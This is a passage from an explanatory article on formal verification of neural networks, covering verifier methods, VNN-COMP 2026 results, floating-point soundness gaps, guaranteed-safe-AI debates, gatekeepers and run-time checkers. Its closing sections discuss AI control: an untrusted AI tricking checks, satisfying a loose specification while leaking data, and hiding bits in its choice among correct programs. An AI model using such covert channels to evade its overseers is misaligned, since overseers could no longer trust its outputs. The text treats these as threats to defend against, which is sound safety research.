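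The verifier can now split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and compute a new bound for each case:

- If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron returns 0 and the second returns at most 1, so f ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first neuron returns exactly x₁ − x₂. Keeping the line for the second neuron gives f ≤ (x₁ − 0.98·x₂ + 0.98)/1.98, which is at most 1.

This completes the proof with two cases instead of four, and nobody had to know what the neurons represent. With the same split, the interval bound is also enough for the original network, because whatever the sign of x₁ − x₂, one ReLU returns 0 and the other returns at most 1.

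This procedure is known as branch and bound. If the bound for a case is still too loose, the verifier splits the case again on another neuron. Once it has split on every neuron, no approximation is left, so the process ends, but it can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, many neurons need no split because they are stable, meaning their inputs keep the same sign over the whole region.

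A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting both input ranges of the original network in half gives four squares, and interval bounds prove f ≤ 1 on each of them. Splitting works best for networks with few inputs.

α,β-CROWN, the leading tool of this type, combines these ideas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. The α part uses gradient ascent to choose the lines that give the tightest final bound. The β part makes use of each split's condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, when it computes the bounds for that case. Both run on a GPU. Many verifiers also search for counterexamples by following the network's gradient towards a violation, since a single valid counterexample settles the question.

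### What people prove with them

The most common property is local robustness. Take an image x* that the network assigns to class c, and a small number ε. The claim is that every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of x* by at most ε also gets class c. In terms of the network's scores, for every other class j,

F(x)_c − F(x)_j > 0

The verifier computes a lower bound for each of these differences. Nobody has to define what a cat looks like, because the specification requires only that the label stay the same. A proof therefore doesn't show that the label is right. It also doesn't cover images farther from x* than the specified distance.

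Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs easier, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, one network has an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 has an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Making a network provably robust to larger changes therefore greatly reduces its ordinary accuracy.

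For small controllers, engineers can write rules that cover whole regions of inputs. The ACAS Xu system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score possible turn instructions. One rule from Katz and colleagues requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. The ten standard rules, four of which apply to all 45 networks, produce 186 claims to check. Reluplex needed hours per network for one of these rules. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per claim, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

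Newer rules can compare two runs of the same network. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions in a benchmark that tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how narrow a proof can be. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. Each claim to be proved is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box. The two best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, which may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers only the classifier and not the language model,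 so a new rewording that the language model places outside the box could still fool the system.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. In 2026, thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The table lists the six tools that answered the most questions, along with SuperSimple, a baseline that uses linear bounds and a counterexample search but never splits.

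| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 60.7% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

SuperSimple found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter of the proofs, so splitting matters mainly for proofs. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, which explains part of the gap. Vibecheck is nearly as strong as the winner, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

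The shares depend on which questions the competition includes. The competing teams vote on the benchmarks for the main track, which probably raises the shares. But the designers of several benchmarks removed questions that simple methods could answer.

A tool loses fifteen times as many points for a wrong answer as it gains for a right one. Wrong answers include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A tool called Agate had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer came in SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to catch false proofs by including hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

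Some false proofs in the competition probably go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In a benchmark of 200 questions about small image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the competition had little chance of exposing a mistake because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

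α,β-CROWN left 208 questions unanswered. Time limits are short, for example 20 seconds for each sentence question, but more time doesn't solve everything. In a separate test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%, and on 14% for the hardest network. The competition's new benchmark draws 60 questions from this set, with extra weight on the slow ones, and α,β-CROWN answered 38.

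### Sizes compared with large language models

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some of these claims allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons may be stable. The difficulty of proving a claim can depend as much on the size of the input region as on the size of the network.

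A language model with 100 billion parameters would be about 700 times as large as VGG16. Such models are transformers, and the benchmark for testing verifiers on transformers uses two image classifiers with only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as the language model. Their designers also kept them shallow and replaced one of the usual types of layer with one that is easier to analyse. α,β-CROWN still solved only 62% of the benchmark's questions, which allowed pixel changes of at most 1/255. A few larger networks in the competition also contain transformer layers, but they have only four or five inputs.

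### Counterexamples on the borderline

Verifiers and the networks they check both run in floating-point arithmetic, so a counterexample may slightly miss the exact conditions. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions within a small tolerance.

But widening the input region can make a true claim false. The two-neuron network satisfies f ≤ 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, for which f = 1.0001. The judges might then have to accept both a proof of the claim and a counterexample to it.

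In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the input conditions exactly. They ran the network on that input with fixed versions of the software and checked the output. If the output violated the claim exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and overruled any tool that had reported a proof. If the output violated the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but the result didn't count against other tools.

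Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Their reference run is a rounded calculation, so a borderline counterexample might fail on another processor or software version. The same problem affects proofs.

### The network proved and the network run

Most verifiers prove a claim about the network's exact mathematical function, and they guard against rounding errors in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that such a proof need not hold for the deployed network, which computes a slightly different function.

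A verifier can prove a claim that is false on the chip if it adds numbers in a different order from the deployed kernel. In bf16, adding 256, 1 and 1 gives 258 if the two ones are added first, but 256 if they are added to 256 one at a time. Suppose the verifier starts with the ones and the kernel starts with 256. The verifier's steps are exact, so its interval contains only 258. The claim "the sum is at least 257" is then true for the exact function and for the verifier's calculation, but false on the chip. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would still be analysing a different calculation from the kernel's.

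Interval arithmetic gives a correct bound if it follows the same order as the deployed code. It starts from 256, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and produces the interval from 256 to 260, which contains both results. But the order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on a GPU it may change from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that if every order is possible, then for some sums a verifier that uses a badly chosen order computes an interval that misses a possible result. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the lowest possible result. Linear bounds have the same weakness, because the verifier must eventually add up constants in some order.

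In experiments, Szász and colleagues showed that every verifier they tested could approve a network that behaves differently once deployed.

A user who downloads weights from a stranger has more reason to worry about rounding errors than one who trained the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for counterexamples to the proofs of a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, the search found none among the test images at the usual values of ε. Counterexamples appeared only when ε was about a millionth or less. But someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger without greatly reducing the network's accuracy. In one such network for handwritten digits, the verifier approved 9,549 test images, and at least 24 of those approvals were false.

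Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier for deployed networks will have to make strong assumptions about the hardware and software. For example, if the deployed network always adds numbers in one known order, the verifier can follow that order.

### Running the network in integers

Another way to avoid the problem is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter unless a sum overflows. The code still rounds when it rescales a number, but engineers can bound the error in advance. Suppose a verifier proves that the exact score for class c exceeds every other score by at least 0.01, and Lohar and colleagues' tool Aster guarantees that each computed score is within 0.001 of the exact one. The computed score for c then exceeds every other by at least 0.008, so the label can't change.

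A verifier can also analyse the integer network directly. When *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* appeared in 2020, tools for quantised networks lagged behind tools for real-valued ones. The NP-completeness result of Alsmann and colleagues suggests that this gap isn't inevitable. For an ordinary number format, a counterexample is a short list of machine numbers that one run of the network can check. So a sound verifier for quantised networks need not be fundamentally slower in the worst case than existing verifiers.

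The problem becomes harder if rules may refer to individual bits and the number format is part of the question. A few digits can specify a format with millions of bits, so a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the question. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point formats, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. For general floating-point formats, it is at least that hard, and perhaps harder. The proof that a moderate amount of memory is enough does not extend to them, because adding two floating-point numbers can require shifting one of them by a very large number of places.

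### Bounds that include rounding

Murray's own method extends a fast robustness check to account for rounding. Let m be the difference between the top score and another score at the image x*. A Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast this difference can change: moving the input by a distance d changes it by at most L·d. If m > L·ε, the two scores keep the same order for every image within distance ε of x*. The constants need computing only once per network, so checking each image takes milliseconds, and Murray notes that others have applied such checks to models with a billion parameters.

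A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be extremely close and still give results a whole rounding step apart. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance D for rounding, so the check becomes, in outline,

m > L·ε + D

D must cover rounding at every permitted input, not only at x*. If m = 0.5, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.3, then L·ε = 0.36, and the check succeeds if D is below 0.14. Standard worst-case bounds for sums hold for any order of additions, so this type of argument should still hold when the order changes.

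In Float32, the allowance often only slightly reduces the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. That share falls from 95.40% to 95.31% for handwritten digits and from 79.54% to 79.08% for pictures of clothing, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. The only comparable public tool, ERAN, certifies almost nothing on four of Murray's five image networks when it runs its analysis in Float32.

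Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point, which many deployed networks use. It also assumes that the hardware rounds every operation separately to the nearest representable number, which rules out fused operations. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the program that certifies the images is separate, unverified Python code.

### Checking a verifier's work in Lean

The wrong answers in VNN-COMP show that verifiers have bugs too. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply a checkable proof for every claim they report as proved.

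*TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) presents a framework that makes this partly possible. A user defines a network in Lean, then uses the same definition to run it, train it and prove properties of it. This avoids a common source of error, in which a tool exports the network to another format and the verifier analyses a slightly different network. As in Kuiper, the types include array shapes, so Lean rejects layers whose shapes don't match.

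For proofs, an outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can supply a certificate that lists the bounds for each neuron, the slopes of the lines and any splits. A checker in Lean recomputes each step and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree. The outside tool doesn't have to be correct, because the checker rejects bad certificates.

The checked methods are still weaker than the unchecked ones. On 30 questions about small classifiers of handwritten digits, in Lean interval bounds proved none and linear bounds proved six, while an outside tool reported 13. The Lean runs also used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed, which Lean's logic can't reason about.

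TorchLean includes an exact model of Float32 that can be used in Lean proofs, but running it is slow. In one experiment, a training step for a controller took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in this model.

TorchLean can also run a network on a GPU, but the proof does not cover the GPU kernels. George and colleagues explicitly assume that each kernel agrees with its definition in Lean, and they support this assumption with tests. A kernel proof could replace the assumption if it accounts for rounding, as the Float32 proofs by Browne, Lee and Salvi do. A proof over the real numbers, such as Volta's, would not account for the difference between the exact network and the deployed one.

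## What can be proved when the task has no formal specification

To verify that a camera system recognises pedestrians correctly, someone would have to write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could run it instead of a neural network.

The formula couldn't always be right anyway, because the pixels don't determine whether a pedestrian is there. A woman at the kerb and a life-size photograph of her on a parked bus can produce the same image, so the formula would give the same answer for both.

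A postcondition for "gives harmless advice" would have to cover what people do with the advice. Dickson (2024) makes this point about misinformation in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. A chatbot's developer can't know whether the recipient will post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical.

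A robustness proof shows that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer. It can't replace a specification, because a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust. Requiring the right answer on a set of labelled pictures excludes this network, but the proofs then cover only pictures nearly identical to the labelled ones, and a new street scene will almost certainly differ from them by more than that.

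Requiring the same answer throughout a larger neighbourhood can force mistakes. Suppose a distant pedestrian in a grey coat differs from the road behind by at most 6 of 255 brightness levels. A network that provably keeps its answer for all changes of up to 8 levels must give the same answer with and without the pedestrian, so one of the two answers is wrong.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

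Some researchers believe that proof can still prevent much of the harm people fear from advanced AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They imagine DNA synthesis machines, drones and data-centre chips that can't operate without a proof of safety.

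In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025), Omohundro writes that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness. He concludes that engineers must design systems from the start to be provably safe.

Omohundro doesn't expect to prove much about the weights of a large transformer. Instead, a "gatekeeper" would control what the AI can do in the world. The AI would have to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets a specification. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is hard, so the gatekeeper could be small and simple.

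Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this into a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system's environment behaves; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. One form of such a guarantee is

for every m in M, Pr(the system violates S in m) ≤ p

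Here S is the specification, p is a small number, and M is the world model, treated as a set of ways the environment might behave. If the real environment behaves like some member of M, the bound holds for it.

### Cautious models of a messy world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool, PropCheck, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

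Ammann replies that a world model has to be cautious but doesn't have to be exact. A model that consists only of the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees leaves out nearly everything about the system, but a proof can rely on it if the claim is true. In the formula, M must be large enough to include the real environment. But the system must be safe in every environment in M, and if M includes everything imaginable, no useful system will meet this requirement.

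The dispute is therefore about whether M can include reality and still be small enough to make proofs possible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the whole approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the claim that it can "risible" and the programme "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it.

Both sides have argued about dangerous viruses. Dickson thinks predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating several years of a human body's life. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

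Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation, which compares every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. A rule requiring this would also block some useful gene therapies, a loss Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. Dickson points out that a sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA, which the rule doesn't cover. Hatfield-Dodds adds that calculations of this kind are far beyond current science.

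Omohundro proposes that a safety board list the permitted sequences and that engineers prove the machine can make only those. This proof is realistic because it only requires comparing strings, without any reasoning about biology, but people must still judge whether the list is safe.

A commenter on Dickson's essay argues that a proof can show that a program does only what its specification allows, but not that its ordinary messages will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule that out, the specification would need to describe every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro proposes verifying the infrastructure as well, so that the server has no such bug. That works only for systems someone has rebuilt and proved correct, and Omohundro expects the transition to such systems to be very difficult.

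Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine.

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally, and recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains instead. Dickson expects proofs about approximate models to make cars and drones safer, but not to guarantee that they won't crash. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but general AI when asked why it matters.

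### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. Its original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the programme cancelled its plan to train specialised AI models because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first application is now cybersecurity,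 with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature.

This partly supports both sides. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but not with modelling the world, and the programme now starts with cases where the world to be modelled is mostly software. But it hasn't given up on physical systems, and its work on them isn't finished.

Other researchers want AI to learn the world model too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a predictive model from experience and a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, says that a model that predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. Errors can enter through the observations, the agent's memory or the choice of action, and later updates can preserve them.

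Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Because these definitions are strict, the result does not rule out a safe and trusted system that sometimes does worse than a person. A gatekeeper that blocks doubtful actions would produce such a system.

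### Compact proofs of accuracy

Another line of work still proves claims about the network, but weaker ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves that at least a certain share of the network's answers are right, rather than all of them.

Their network is a transformer with one attention layer. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

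Each proof uses a program C that takes the network's weights and returns a number. Gross and colleagues prove once that, for every set of weights W,

C(W) ≤ the share of inputs on which the network with weights W is right

They then run C on the trained weights. After retraining, they have to repeat only this run. The simplest C tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which is possible here but not for a model with a large vocabulary or long inputs.

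To find a shorter calculation, the researchers worked out how the network works. It gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. For the input 17, 5, 42, 30, the 42 therefore gets about 2.8 million times as much attention as the 30, and the network returns 42.

The next proof needs only part of this explanation. Whether a wrong answer beats 42 depends on a sum with one term for each position. If 17 contributes more to the wrong answer than 5 does, replacing the 5 with a second 17 can only make an error more likely. So if the network is right with two 17s and with two 5s, it is right with one of each. C can skip most of the mixed inputs, provided it also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers.

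Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they treat all sufficiently small numbers together and replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation plus an allowance for error.

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Skips mixed inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
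| Also uses cheap error bounds for two parts of the network | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The first shortcut makes the calculation about four million times shorter and lowers the proved bound by less than five percentage points. The next shortens it by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. Proofs of the same length gave better bounds for networks that fit the explanation more closely.

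The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. As with rounding errors, when the signs of the errors are unknown, a proof has to cover the case where none of them cancel, and the resulting overestimate compounds from layer to layer. If each layer adds 32 numbers with errors of the same size, the error typically grows about 32-fold over two layers, but 1,024-fold in the worst case. In the transformer, approximating each matrix separately gave an error bound so much larger than the actual error that the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

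Gross and colleagues left larger models to future work, including those with the ReLU-type layers that most transformers contain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Nobody appears to have published a comparable bound for a language model in everyday use.

### Proving a checker instead of the network

Engineers can instead leave the network unproved and prove a small program that checks each of its outputs. If an output fails the check, a simple fallback takes over. For a controller that reads the state s of a vehicle and chooses an action u, each pass through the control loop is

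```
u := network(s)
if not check(s, u):
    u := fallback(s)
apply u
```

The proof needs a condition R, meaning roughly "the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe from here". R is a loop invariant, and there are four things to prove:

- R holds at the start.
- If R holds of s, then s is safe.
- If R holds of s and the check accepts u, then R still holds after the vehicle carries out u.
- If R holds of s, then R still holds after the vehicle carries out the fallback action.

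Every state the vehicle reaches is therefore safe. The proof treats u as an arbitrary value, so it is valid for any network, including a retrained one. The system must also run the fallback if the network's output arrives too late.

Ammann describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Its check can cover as few as two steps ahead, because it only tests whether the backup controller could still recover. For complicated machines, even R may be too hard to write by hand. The ARIA plan suggests training a network to propose a mathematical certificate that plays a similar role, and having a trusted checker verify it.

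### A car that can always stop

Take a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. It is d metres away and travels at v metres per second. Its brakes can always slow it by at least b = 5 m/s², so its stopping distance is v²/(2b). The condition R is that the car can still stop in time:

v²/(2b) ≤ d

The network picks an acceleration u every T = 0.1 seconds. The check calculates the speed and distance at the end of that time,

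v′ = v + uT

d′ = d − vT − uT²/2

and accepts u if v′ is not negative and v′²/(2b) ≤ d′. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s².

Suppose the car is 12 metres away at 10 m/s, and the network keeps asking for an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Requested action | Distance left afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.99 m | 10.40 m | Accepted |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 9.96 m | 10.82 m | Rejected |
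| Fallback: brake at 5 m/s² | 9.995 m | 9.41 m | Used instead |

While the car brakes, the distance left and the stopping distance both fall by vT − bT²/2 in each step, so the margin between them stays at about 0.59 metres and the car stops that far from the obstacle. A request to brake at 2.5 m/s² would also have passed, so the network could have avoided the emergency stop.

A rule that a car must avoid hitting anything solid, whether a person or a cardboard box, is easy to state because it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. But a car that follows this rule will sometimes brake for things that don't matter.

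### What the checker takes for granted

The proof assumes that d is correct. If the obstacle is a metre closer than the sensor reports, the error exceeds the car's 0.59-metre margin and the car hits it. Engineers can subtract the sensor's largest possible error from d, and with an allowance of one metre the check would have rejected the first request too. But if the distance comes from a network that failed to detect a pedestrian, no fixed allowance is enough. The model also doesn't include the possibility that the pedestrian walks towards the car.

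It also assumes that b is correct. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car would need 13 metres to stop from 10.2 m/s. It would have only 10.99 metres left, so it would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s. A smaller value of b would prevent this but make the car brake earlier on dry roads.

A run-time monitor can test such assumptions by comparing real behaviour with the model's predictions. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. Its designers trained it in simulation and modelled the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proved how large the model's error can be. A monitor could detect bounces that don't match the model and switch to a backup controller.

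The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real, which overlooks this condition. The check may come too late, however, since a monitor can't detect that a car's brakes are weak until they are used.

F-16 fighters have carried a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path in an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored terrain map. At the last moment when escape is still possible, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Here the pilot is the unproved controller. The system illustrates the architecture, not a machine-checked proof, and its protection depends on the accuracy of the map.

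In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real vehicles. According to the ARIA plan, the verified components withstood sustained attack by professional hackers, even on a manned helicopter. A run-time checker needs such a foundation, because the proof about its code is no use if other software can overwrite the checker's memory.

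The method also needs a property that a program can check before the output takes effect. The car's check takes a few multiplications, but no similar calculation can decide whether advice is harmless. Developers can have a second trained network judge the advice, but that network has no proof of correctness either.

### When the output is a program with a proof

If the AI's output is code, the AI can submit a program S together with a proof of {P} S {Q}. The system runs S only if a proof assistant accepts the proof, and otherwise keeps the old program. AI-written GPU kernels and the Axon compiler's optimisations can be safe to use in the same way, without anyone having to trust the AI. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says that a proof checker is harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for connections to power grids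 and water systems.

The largest result so far concerns existing code. Researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash (also described in Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

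The researchers turned those tests into specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs are in Rocq and total about 180 million lines. The proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction, compared with 183 per instruction for the xv6 operating system, which has a more demanding specification. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

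This worked for so many libraries because "never crashes" means the same thing for all of them, so nobody had to specify what each one should do. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. A published standard describes the correct behaviour of one component, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, and Claude proved that the code follows the standard.

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications become the main constraint. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Lean model of existing software and found problems that led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the software is correct, because the proofs are about the model and the specification that the AI wrote.

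A specification can also allow too much. If it requires only that a routine return a sorted list, a program that sorts the list and then sends a copy to a stranger satisfies it. A frame condition like those in s2n-bignum, which list everything the code may change, would rule this out.

An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 different programs meet the specification, picking one of them can convey 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This suits a problem with a single solution, but many different programs can meet almost any program specification. For those cases, Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice can carry.
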